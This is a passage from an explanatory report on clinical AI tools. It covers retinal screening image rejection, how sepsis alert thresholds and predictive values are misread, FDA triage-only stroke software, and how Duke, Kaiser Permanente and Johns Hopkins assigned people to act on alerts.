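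The study could not show whether patients were better off, because every patient had the system, leaving no comparison group. In their commentary on the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) object that the expected benefits, such as more patients attending their referrals, are "implied but unproven". They also point out that the Thai program's existing graders are not retina specialists, so the results might change if those graders did the checking. Referred patients may also find no specialist available.

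Referrals could be a problem at national scale. In the study, 2,412 patients (31.5%) were referred for retinopathy, macular edema, poor eyesight or ungradable images. If Thailand met its target of screening 60% of 4.5 million patients and referred the same share, it would produce about 850,000 referrals a year, or more than 4,000 for each of its 200 retinal specialists. Other eye doctors could see many of these patients, and the share referred might fall in repeat screenings. But at that volume, even a modest drop in unnecessary image rejections would free many appointments.

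### Retinal screening in 2025 and 2026

Google has since moved from research towards routine use. It announced in *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* that it was licensing the model to partners in India and Thailand, who would seek local regulatory approval. Wang (2025), Google's director for Thailand, set a goal with the Thai company Perceptra of about one million free screenings over ten years. That averages about 100,000 a year, less than 4% of the number Thailand needs to meet its target. The health ministry has also registered a study, *Expansion of Integrated AI Solution for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Thailand*, which covers screening by AI and by healthcare staff. Hassidim and Chou (2026) reported in *Google Research at The Check Up* more than one million screenings across India, Thailand and Australia by March 2026.

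The system has remained accurate in use. In the Indian sample, from 45 sites between 2019 and 2023, its sensitivity for severe or proliferative disease was 97.0%, and its referral rules caught the few cases that it graded too mildly. Most of the study's authors work for Google or its partners, but the company did publish how its product performed after launch, which Brant and colleagues believe no other maker of approved eye AI had done at that scale. About a fifth of photographs in the same data were ungradable, so the rejection problem remained.

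Other systems also reject images. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, tested IDx-DR, an American system that gives results without a doctor reading the images, on 1,716 patients with undilated pupils at a German diabetes center. The system rejected the photographs of 438 patients (25.5%), and another 133 lacked the full set of images. Its sensitivity for more-than-mild disease was 90.2% among patients it could analyze but only 52.7% among all patients, because the second figure counts patients who had the disease but got no result as missed cases.

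Which figure is fairer depends on what the clinic does with patients who have no usable result. Poschkamp and colleagues calculated that if all of them saw an eye doctor, IDx-DR would generate 900 referrals and miss only two severe cases, but 571 of those referrals would be for missing or unreadable photographs. A second system, RetCAD, which gives a disease score even for poor photographs, would generate 369 referrals and miss 13 severe cases. The two systems also set their disease thresholds differently, so image quality explains only part of the gap. A strict quality threshold can be safer, but only if patients whose photographs are rejected go to their eye appointments.

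LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that people who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend specialist follow-up as those in the comparison group. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues tested several systems in England's national screening program and found high sensitivity for medium-risk and high-risk disease (*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*). They propose using the systems to sort photographs for human graders, which keeps a person involved in the cases most likely to matter.

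The people who operate the cameras are becoming less specialized. CNA's *India turns to AI to improve healthcare access* describes a Mumbai eye hospital that uses AI from the Indian company Remidio so that "less-trained people" can do the first stage of screening. The quality of their training therefore matters more, particularly when no doctor reads the photographs.

In the United States, the FDA authorized IDx-DR in April 2018 after Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) had tested it on 900 people in primary care, as reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. The agency's special controls for this type of software require the manufacturer to provide training in taking and processing good-quality images, and to test how the training affects users' performance. A clinic can continue that test by counting each operator's rejected photographs. If one nurse has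 far more rejections than colleagues who use the same camera on similar patients, she probably needs more training. If everyone's rate is high, the clinic should first check the room, the camera and the threshold.

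## Sepsis scores and stroke flags: how a threshold is misread

Google chose the image-quality threshold for the Thai clinics, but each hospital sets its own threshold for the Epic Sepsis Model. The model comes from Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to a large share of American hospitals. It scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and staff see an alert when the score reaches the threshold.

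Hospitals have good reason to want early warning of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Doctors often can't tell whether a patient has sepsis while it is developing, as the physician Karandeep Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A hospital afraid of missing cases will be tempted to set a low threshold, and its staff then need to know how that changes what an alert means.

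### What the score means and who sets the threshold

The model produces a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the patient's record. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Singh says the first version's score was the percent chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan's hospital issued alerts at 6, and many others used 5 or 6. Even if the scores were perfectly accurate, a patient who scored 6 would have had a 94% chance of not developing sepsis in those six hours. The alert was a reason to check the patient, and a nurse who took it for a diagnosis would usually have been wrong.

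Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses the same scale, but its scores have a different meaning. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 on the new version does not mean a 60% risk. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2025 the new version was running at 95 organizations with 731 hospitals, while more than 100 organizations still had the old one. A nurse who changes jobs may therefore see a familiar score that has a different meaning at the new hospital.

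Both versions look for patterns that often precede sepsis rather than detecting it directly, and other illnesses produce the same patterns. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) quotes Anand Habib, a physician who had a patient with a rapidly worsening lung disease. The man was short of breath and his heart was racing, so a sepsis warning appeared two or three times a day. Habib thought each warning left the nurses wondering whether they were failing the patient.

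Epic trained the first version on past cases identified from billing codes, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh objects that this teaches a model to predict the sepsis clinicians recognize, at the time they recognize it, whereas hospitals mostly want help with the cases clinicians miss. This is a fault in the model rather than in its use, but a nurse could not have learned of it from the alert.

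Epic told Becker's Hospital Review in 2023 that each organization chooses its threshold, the score at which alerts appear. In an earlier statement, quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the right threshold depends on who receives the alert. A low threshold suits a rapid response team, a small group that assesses deteriorating patients throughout the hospital and is willing to check many of them. A higher threshold, which produces fewer false alarms, suits nurses and attending physicians (the senior doctors in charge of a patient's care). By Epic's reasoning, a hospital that sends every nurse alerts set at the rapid response team's threshold is misusing the model, however accurate it is.

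### The Michigan validation of 2021

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), from Singh's group, is the best-known test of the first version. It covered 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them, about 7%. With the threshold at 6, the patient counts were as follows:

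| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other two-thirds. It flagged 6,971 of all 38,455 patients, an alert rate of 18%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis (the positive predictive value), so clinicians would have to check about eight of them to find one case. A flagged patient was less than twice as likely to have sepsis as the average patient in the hospital.

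Even the 12% is generous, because it counts each patient once and treats an alert as correct if sepsis develops at any later point in the stay. Healthcare Innovation reports that, on a stricter count from the same study, clinicians would need 109 assessments to find one case of sepsis in the next four hours if they reassessed a patient each time the score exceeded 6. It also reports 15 patients per case when only the first alert counts, but the University of Michigan gives 8, which fits the table.

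Michigan found that the model had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so it measures how well the score ranks patients. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Many news reports misread the 0.63 as the share of patients the model classified correctly. That share was about 80%, but software that never issued an alert would have scored 93%, since most patients don't have sepsis.

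Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong and attributed the gap to different definitions of sepsis and its onset. His group also did not count scores recorded after a clinician had intervened, because an alert at that point would come too late to help.

The alerts most likely to help were those for the 183 flagged patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics in time. Epic argued that the model would probably have caught these patients in real use. That may be so, but there was only one such patient for every 38 alerts, and somebody would have had to act on the right one. The 183 were 7% of all the patients with sepsis, not 7% of those whose sepsis clinicians had missed, as Jercich and MedCity News both reported. Roughly 40% of the 1,709 unflagged patients with sepsis also went without timely antibiotics, so the model flagged about 21% of the patients whose treatment was late, which is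 better than 7% but still poor.

Epic also objected to the threshold, calling the researchers' setup hypothetical and saying they had picked a low value suited to a rapid response team. But Michigan's own hospital used 6 on its wards, and Jercich notes that 6 was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alerts, but the model already missed two-thirds of the cases and would have missed more. When a 2023 study of the same model found that its alerts came too late, Epic replied that those researchers had set the threshold several points higher than most of its customers did. Each reply is reasonable as an answer to one study. However, changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, and a model that ranks patients as weakly as this one did at Michigan will make many errors at any setting.

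### What a lower threshold costs

The positive predictive value depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, which is the share of all patients who have the condition.

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Positive predictive value is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts. In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom will develop sepsis, and is choosing between two thresholds for the same model.

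| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis flagged | 30 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Patients with sepsis missed | 20 | 10 |
| Patients without sepsis flagged | 57 of 950 | 190 of 950 |
| Total alerts | 87 | 230 |
| Positive predictive value | 34% | 17% |

The lower threshold finds ten more patients with sepsis but produces 133 more false alerts. Only 10 of the 143 extra alerts (7%) are correct, a much lower share than the average for all alerts. If each check takes five minutes, staff spend about 12 hours on the extra alerts to find those ten patients, some of whom a nurse or doctor would have noticed anyway. A rapid response team might think this an excellent use of its time, but a ward nurse who gets the same alerts between other tasks may stop reading them. The hospital could then miss some of the 30 cases that the higher threshold would have caught.

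By the same formula, an alert can mean different things in different places. If the lower threshold keeps its sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 80% at a hospital where only 20 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, it produces 16 true alerts and 196 false ones. The positive predictive value falls from 17% to 8%, although the model works as well as before.

With the real model, raising the threshold helps only up to a point. Dutta and colleagues found that the new version's positive predictive value never exceeded 50% in their hospitals, meaning that no more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis, even at scores so high that few patients reached them.

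### The newer model at four health systems

Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four American health systems. They used the scores it produced in live use after each system switched to it. To compare the systems fairly, they found the score threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
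|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits and stays with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version did better than the old one at all four systems and at every threshold. On the same patients, the old version had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a positive predictive value between 7% and 14%. The 2021 figures no longer describe Epic's current product, but they remain relevant to organizations that have not upgraded.

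The third row of the table matters most to a hospital choosing a threshold. If Michigan and Emory swapped thresholds, neither would see anything wrong on the screen, but Michigan, using Emory's 37, would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and probably far fewer. Emory, using Michigan's 14, would catch more cases but send its staff many more false alerts.

A better model does not always give more trustworthy alerts either. AUROC and specificity were highest at MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital that serves many poor and uninsured patients, yet an alert there was less likely to be correct than one in Oregon. Sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth, so even though there were few false alarms per hundred patients, they outnumbered true alerts by four to one.

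Wong and colleagues think the model is better at recognizing sepsis that patients already have when they arrive at the hospital than sepsis that develops on the ward. It did best where more cases began in the emergency department. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a similar pattern for the old version, which performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The sickest patients are the hardest to sort because so many already look as if they might have sepsis.

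The number of alerts staff have to deal with to find one patient who will develop sepsis depends on the time window. It is 21 to 35 for sepsis within 12 hours and 24 to 69 for sepsis within four hours. For sepsis at any point during the stay, it is only 4 to 8, which could be good enough for putting a patient on a watch list but is a weak basis for starting antibiotics.

The study could make the model look more accurate than it is. The researchers counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians had taken cultures and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt a clinician to do both, so it could help a case meet the definition used to judge whether the alert was right. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died.

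TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports on a review of 22 studies in which Epic's sepsis model had an average AUROC of 0.65. An Epic spokesperson replied that most of those studies concerned older models and that the current one has built-in localization "designed to address the site-level variability." The spokesperson also cited the four-system study as independent validation.

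The first point is correct, but the second is only partly convincing. All four health systems tuned the model on their own past patients before switching it on, so the differences in the table remained after tuning. They might have been larger without it, but the study had no untuned version for comparison. In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the untuned version at three hospitals near Boston, using the threshold of 25 that Epic suggests for a first evaluation. Its sensitivity was 62%, its positive predictive value was 14.5% and its AUROC was 0.86, all close to what the tuned versions achieved elsewhere. The patients were different, so this comparison can't show how much tuning helps, but it suggests that a hospital should measure the improvement before relying on it.

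### When staff read silence as an all-clear

A patient without an alert may still have sepsis. In the Michigan study of 2021, 5.4% of the unflagged patients had it, compared with 6.6% of all patients. The risk for unflagged patients was therefore only about a fifth lower than the overall risk, so the absence of an alert should give doctors little reassurance.

The usual measure of how far to trust the absence of an alert is the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who do not have the condition. It is almost automatically high when the condition is rare. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a test of Epic's separate model for children on 166,943 emergency visits in New York. The model caught 36% of the 189 sepsis cases and had a negative predictive value of 99%. The article concludes that clinicians can be nearly certain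 an unflagged child does not have sepsis, but they could be nearly certain without the model, because only about one visit in 900 involved sepsis. Together with a positive predictive value of 3%, these figures imply that an unflagged child's risk was about 0.07%, compared with 0.11% for all the children. The researchers warned that hospitals using the model to meet screening requirements might get "a false sense of security."

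Epic advises against using the new adult model's scores in the first hour if the patient's blood count is not yet available. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that gap, which excluded 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting those patients as missed lowers sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. A doctor in the emergency department who sees no alert during that gap can't infer whether the patient has sepsis, but the screen may look the same as it does for a patient with a low score.

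The FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter to health care providers, addresses the same mistake in stroke care. A large vessel occlusion is a blockage in one of the brain's main arteries and a common cause of stroke. Doctors need to find it quickly because early treatment may limit the damage. The software analyzes each brain scan as soon as it is available and, if it finds signs of a possible blockage, alerts the stroke team so a physician can look at that scan first. Fierce Biotech names products from Viz.ai and RapidAI as examples.

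The FDA permits this software only for triage, which means deciding which scans to read first. The software does not diagnose, and it does not remove any scan from the queue. The agency wrote in a letter that real-world use suggested some providers might not know this. It warned that anyone who relied on the software for a diagnosis could miss a blockage or find it too late, and that patients could be injured or die. The letter does not count or describe any such cases, so it does not show how common the misuse was.

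Stroke-flagging software is safe only because a physician eventually reads every scan. An unflagged scan still needs the usual reading by a physician because the software misses some blockages in the arteries it examines and may not examine every artery. The FDA tells clinicians to check the product's labeling for which arteries the manufacturer designed and tested it for. A patient with stroke symptoms may also have a different problem, such as a bleed, that software built to find blockages isn't designed to detect.

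Suppose that 100 of 1,000 scans show a large blockage and the software flags 90 of those 100. If physicians read all 1,000, they can still find the other ten, though perhaps later than without the software, because flagged scans move ahead of them in the queue. If the stroke team treats an unflagged scan as negative and turns to other patients, those ten people may miss the period in which treatment works. In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, the physician Vivek Bansal suggests that any over-reliance may come from teams trying to do the right thing under severe time pressure. That seems plausible, and if so, staff would need to remember a reminder about intended use when they have the least time to recall it. When the FDA updated the letter in July 2023, it added a study of such software's accuracy in practice but did not change its advice.

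### Setting a threshold the hospital can live with

A hospital can choose its threshold from its own data by first running the model in shadow mode. Dutta and colleagues did this with the new Epic model at the nine Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts, scoring 198,494 visits and stays over almost six months. For all patients together, a threshold of 9 gave the best balance between missed cases and false alerts, catching 82% of sepsis cases with a positive predictive value of 11%. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the best threshold was 18, which caught 69% of cases with a positive predictive value of 20% but would have flagged more than a third of those patients.

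They also found that the positive predictive value depends on which definition of sepsis the hospital adopts. At a score of 9, it was 11.4% under the definition most researchers use. They report 6.8% under Medicare's definition for judging hospital quality and 5.9% under the one public health officials use for surveillance, though not necessarily at the same score. A hospital that buys the model to improve its quality ratings but quotes the research figure to its nurses will overstate how often the alerts are right. The model also ranked patients much better in the emergency department (an AUROC of 0.90) than in intensive care (0.76), so a hospital might reasonably use it only in the emergency department.

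Dutta's group and Tuttle's group both tested shadow mode as a way of measuring accuracy. Neither study compared patients at a hospital using a locally chosen threshold with patients at a hospital using the default.

To set an alert budget, a hospital works out how many alerts its staff can properly investigate in a shift, then looks for a threshold that stays within that number. In the Mass General Brigham figures, a threshold score of 9 would flag about 250 patients a day across nine hospitals, an average of 14 per hospital in a 12-hour shift. One or two of those 14 would have sepsis. If each hospital could handle only six alerts a shift, the threshold would have to rise until the model caught only about 60% of cases. The nine hospitals together would then have about 140 fewer false alerts a day and miss roughly eight more patients with sepsis. These are averages over very different hospitals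 and count only one alert per patient, so a real budget would have to allow for repeat alerts.

With the numbers side by side, the hospital has to make a decision it might otherwise leave to a default setting. If managers find eight more missed patients a day unacceptable, they can pay for more people to answer alerts. The risk is that they will set the alert budget to fit their existing staff and forget the missed cases, which don't appear on any screen. They also need to check the budget regularly, because the number of alerts can change even when the threshold doesn't. Fierce Healthcare reported that sepsis alerts rose by 43% when the pandemic began, even though hospitals had canceled elective operations and had fewer patients overall.

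Researchers have barely tested alert budgets. Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues (2026) include them among the safeguards for clinical AI in *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement*, but they describe the framework as a set of hypotheses and offer no patient data. The nearest evidence concerns a different Epic score, the Deterioration Index. *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes 11 New Jersey hospitals that sent alerts to rapid response teams only when a patient reached the highest-risk threshold. Mortality among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The report compares periods before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed, and it can't separate the effect of the threshold from that of having a dedicated team to answer the alerts.

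Many hospitals try to reduce alerts by muting them for some hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence and found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts, though most of the remaining ones were still false. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same silence, the model's AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours fell from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than chance. They think that patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alert, which then suppresses the one that would have come at the right time. In practice, a nurse who saw the early alert might watch the patient more closely. Still, a hospital that mutes alerts should check which later ones it loses.

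The easiest remedy is to state on the screen what a flag means and what its absence means. For the old model at Michigan, the message could have been: "About 1 in 8 patients with this flag develop sepsis during their stay. The tool misses about 2 in 3 cases." A screen could also distinguish a low score from a missing one, and stroke software could list the arteries it examines beside every unflagged scan. Neither the sepsis studies above nor the FDA's letter reports a test of whether such wording changes what clinicians do.

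One authorized product already shows more than a single cut-off. In *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction*, Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues (2024) describe a score with four risk levels. Each level has a likelihood ratio, the number by which a clinician multiplies the odds of sepsis after seeing the result, ranging from 0.1 for low risk to 8.3 for very high risk. If a patient's risk was 10% beforehand, a "very high" result raises it to about 48% and a "low" result reduces it to about 1%. If the risk was 3%, a "very high" result raises it to only about 20%. The researchers showed that the levels predict sepsis and death, but this doesn't establish whether clinicians read four levels more accurately than one flag. Any percentage on the screen would also have to be based on the hospital's own patients, and someone would have to update it whenever the threshold or the patients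 changed.

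## Duke and Kaiser Permanente: naming who answers the alert

Even a well-worded alert may not tell a nurse whether she can decline to act on it. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, got a sepsis alert for a man with leukemia. She felt certain that it was a false alarm and that the software had not accounted for his cancer. As she understood the hospital's rules, she had to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an override, and she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew his blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs, and the test came back negative. Becker's Hospital Review relayed her account from the Wall Street Journal in June 2023.

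The hospital gave the Journal a different account of its rules. It said that it recommended drawing blood after a sepsis alert but did not require it, and that it did not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they did something "blatantly against standards of care." It said a nurse who strongly disagreed with an alert should use her judgment and contact the physician.

Both accounts may be accurate, because a protocol can be optional on paper while the nurses who follow it believe it is compulsory. Even by the hospital's account, the nurse still has to go to a physician, which is close to what Beebe said she would have had to do, and she has to guess what counts as a blatant breach. The negative test doesn't prove that she should have overridden the alert, because leukemia weakens the immune system and doctors have good reason to test such patients readily. But she and her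 hospital should have agreed on who could make the decision.

National Nurses United, a nurses' union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of those roughly 250 nurses, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. These figures are a poor guide to hospitals in general, because the union has an interest in its members' authority at work and nurses with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. The nurses were also reporting what they believed the rules to be, which in Beebe's case differed from the hospital's version, but a nurse who wrongly thinks she can't override an alert will still act as if she can't.

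Penalties for overriding can also encourage automation bias. Clinicians warned the Journal that penalized staff will rely more on the software, and a Michigan nurse who trains others said newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work that sets four conditions for effective oversight of an AI system: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, control over one's own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. Beebe was confident she had the knowledge but thought she lacked the power. Faas and colleagues asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of student tests, and one of the participants' main requests was to understand their own role clearly. Grading tests is very different from nursing, but Duke University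 Hospital in North Carolina had already built a sepsis system around much the same idea.

### Sepsis Watch, from dashboard to treatment

Duke had tried automatic warnings before. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) report that one pop-up appeared more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff canceled 86% of the notifications. Clinicians also thought most failures in sepsis treatment came from poor follow-up rather than from missing the sepsis. The team behind the replacement, Sepsis Watch, therefore designed the model and the division of work together. It went live in the emergency department in November 2018.

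A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team carries a tablet that lists the patients in the emergency department. The model gives each patient a new risk score every hour, and separate software checks every five minutes whether anyone already meets the criteria for sepsis. Patients who meet the criteria appear on black cards, and those at high risk, with a score above 60%, appear on red ones. The positive predictive value at that threshold was only 20%, so anyone who read the score as a probability would have overestimated the risk at least threefold. It probably helped that the designers replaced the number with colored categories.

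For each black or red card, the nurse reads the patient's record and phones the attending physician in the emergency department. The nurse may not diagnose sepsis or start treatment. If the attending decides the patient doesn't need sepsis treatment, the nurse moves the card to a list of screened patients. If the attending decides to treat, the nurse moves it to a treatment list and tracks the steps that Medicare expects within three and six hours, including blood cultures, antibiotics and a test for lactate, a warning sign of poor circulation. The nurse calls again if a step is missing. The first call is a real human review point because no patient reaches the treatment list until the attending has made a judgment.

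Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) report in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that Duke also settled on a suitable alert load for one nurse, up to four high-risk alerts an hour. On an average day, about 14 patients met the sepsis criteria and about seven were at high risk. The hospital ran the system in shadow mode for three months before launch, and clinical leaders checked the threshold by reviewing 50 high-risk cases.

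The nurses and the emergency physicians got different training. The nurses attended in-person sessions that included a refresher on sepsis. They practiced each step on a test version of the app filled with invented patients, then discussed who was responsible for what. During the first two weeks of live use, project staff also trained them one-to-one on their shifts. The physicians heard about the program at faculty meetings and by email, and did not see the app.

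Starting four months after the launch, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven of the physicians for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020). One nurse recalled that physicians at first asked who she was and whether the call had to do with a lawsuit. The physicians worried about a malpractice claim if they declined to treat a flagged patient who then developed sepsis. Duke had told the nurses exactly what to do, but many physicians didn't yet know what the call meant for them.

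### The work the nurses added

*Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) describes what it took to make Sepsis Watch usable. Elish and Watkins argue that a new system breaks existing working relationships, and that somebody has to mend them before it can function. At Duke, this "repair work" fell mostly to the rapid response nurses. Elish and Watkins think hospitals tend to overlook and undervalue such work.

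The phone call reversed the usual chain of command, because a nurse was now prompting an attending physician about a diagnosis. Hao (2023), in *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*, quotes one nurse's first reaction to the plan: "Are you kidding me?" The nurses and physicians worked in different parts of the hospital and often had no prior relationship. Head nurses held pizza parties to build their colleagues' support for the project.

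The nurses worked out their own ways of making the calls acceptable. Sandhu and colleagues found that they avoided phoning just before a shift change, grouped patients from the same area into one call, and asked whether it was a good time to talk. Some mentioned a detail from the record early on to show that they had read it. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* adds that the nurses asked how physicians were doing to judge their mood. A hospital that bought the software and copied the job description would not get these skills.

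Duke also kept correcting the roles after launch. At first the nurse followed up on missing treatments through a charge nurse, who was supposed to tell the bedside nurse, but the hospital soon had her call the bedside nurse directly. Later it stopped requiring calls about patients whose physicians had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment. A committee of nursing, physician and administrative leaders had authority over these roles and approved the changes.

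How much patients gained is less clear. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed the system, claims that Duke has doubled its compliance with Medicare's three-hour steps. Before the launch, 51% of patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department had their antibiotics, lactate test and blood cultures on time. Doubling that would give more than 100%, so the institute must have counted compliance differently. Hao reports a dramatic fall in sepsis deaths, but the evidence was managers' and clinicians' impressions.

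Even if care did improve, the model may not be the only cause. According to Royer (2020), in *Repairing Innovation*, a summary of the study, Elish and Watkins wonder whether the nurses' calls helped simply by keeping sepsis in physicians' minds. One physician told Sandhu and colleagues about imagining the Sepsis Watch staff upstairs "looking down on me" and waiting for the phone to ring. Another had noticed that ordering blood cultures almost always led to a call an hour later. The physician learned nothing new about the infection from that call, but it may still have prompted faster treatment.

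### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

At Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, nurses at a remote center screen the software's alerts before contacting the hospital. The software, called Advance Alert Monitor, estimates the risk that an adult outside intensive care will deteriorate within the next 12 hours, from sepsis or any other cause. The remote nurses review the patient's record and, if they are concerned, phone the rapid response nurse at the patient's hospital, who assesses the patient and discusses next steps with the physician. Ward staff don't receive the raw alerts, so a false alarm that the remote nurses recognize never interrupts them.

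Escobar and colleagues (2020) evaluated the program in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*. Kaiser introduced it at 19 hospitals in Northern California at different times between August 2016 and February 2019. The researchers could therefore compare 15,487 hospital stays in which a patient reached the alert threshold while the program was running with 28,462 in which a patient reached it at a hospital that had not yet started the program. Patients in the first group were less likely to die within 30 days (adjusted relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). If 20 of every 100 such patients would otherwise have died, that is about three fewer deaths per 100 patients.

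Kaiser's evidence is much stronger than Duke's because the groups are large, the outcome is death rather than a completed checklist, and every patient compared had reached the same threshold. But Kaiser did not assign patients or hospitals at random. Patients from before the launch were treated at earlier dates on average, so other improvements in care could account for part of the difference, and adjustment can only correct for differences the researchers measured. Kaiser's hospitals also share records, management and working methods, which may make a remote team easier to run there than among unconnected hospitals.

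### TREWS and the treating clinician

Johns Hopkins developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which sends sepsis alerts directly to the treating clinician, with no separate nurse to screen them. The clinician opens a page in the patient's record and confirms or dismisses the suspicion of sepsis. At clinicians' request, the version at one hospital alerts only after a sign of organ dysfunction appears, which makes false alarms less likely but gives less warning.

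| | Sepsis Watch | Advance Alert Monitor | TREWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to see the alert | Rapid response nurse | Nurse at a remote center | Treating clinician |
| That person's task | Check the record and phone the attending | Check the record and phone the hospital's rapid response nurse | Confirm or dismiss sepsis |
| Who decides on treatment | Emergency attending | Patient's physician | Treating clinician |
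| Comparison used to judge it | Before and after launch | Hospitals with and without the program | Alerts with and without prompt confirmation |

Clinicians responded to most TREWS alerts. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022) covers five hospitals, where the system issued 31,591 alerts over 469,419 patient visits and stays. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and for 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. By contrast, staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026. A hospital can therefore get alerts answered without a go-between, at least when the alerts are fairly selective and the clinician has a definite question to answer.

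*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, describes the best-known TREWS result, which comes from a 2022 study by Adams and colleagues that drew on more than 590,000 patient encounters. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they acted later or not at all. Both groups had alerts, so the study can't show how patients would have done without TREWS.

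It also does not prove that the prompt response saved the patients. Clinicians respond faster when the illness is easy to recognize, when they already suspect sepsis, or when the ward is well staffed, and each of these could improve survival on its own. Suppose an alert changes nobody's treatment. 500 patients have obvious sepsis and 12% of them die, while another 500 have sepsis that is hard to recognize and 20% of them die. Clinicians promptly confirm 70% of the obvious cases and 30% of the difficult ones. Then 72 of the 500 promptly confirmed patients die (14.4%), compared with 88 of the other 500 (17.6%), a 3.2-point gap that the alert did not cause.

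Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences between their patients, which should remove some of this distortion, but a patient's record won't show how puzzling the case looked at the bedside or how busy the doctor was. The comparison could also understate the benefit, if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who are closest to death. Commercial interests are another reason to want independent confirmation. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that Bayesian Health, a company spun off from Johns Hopkins, led and managed the deployment at every site.

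### What an extra person costs

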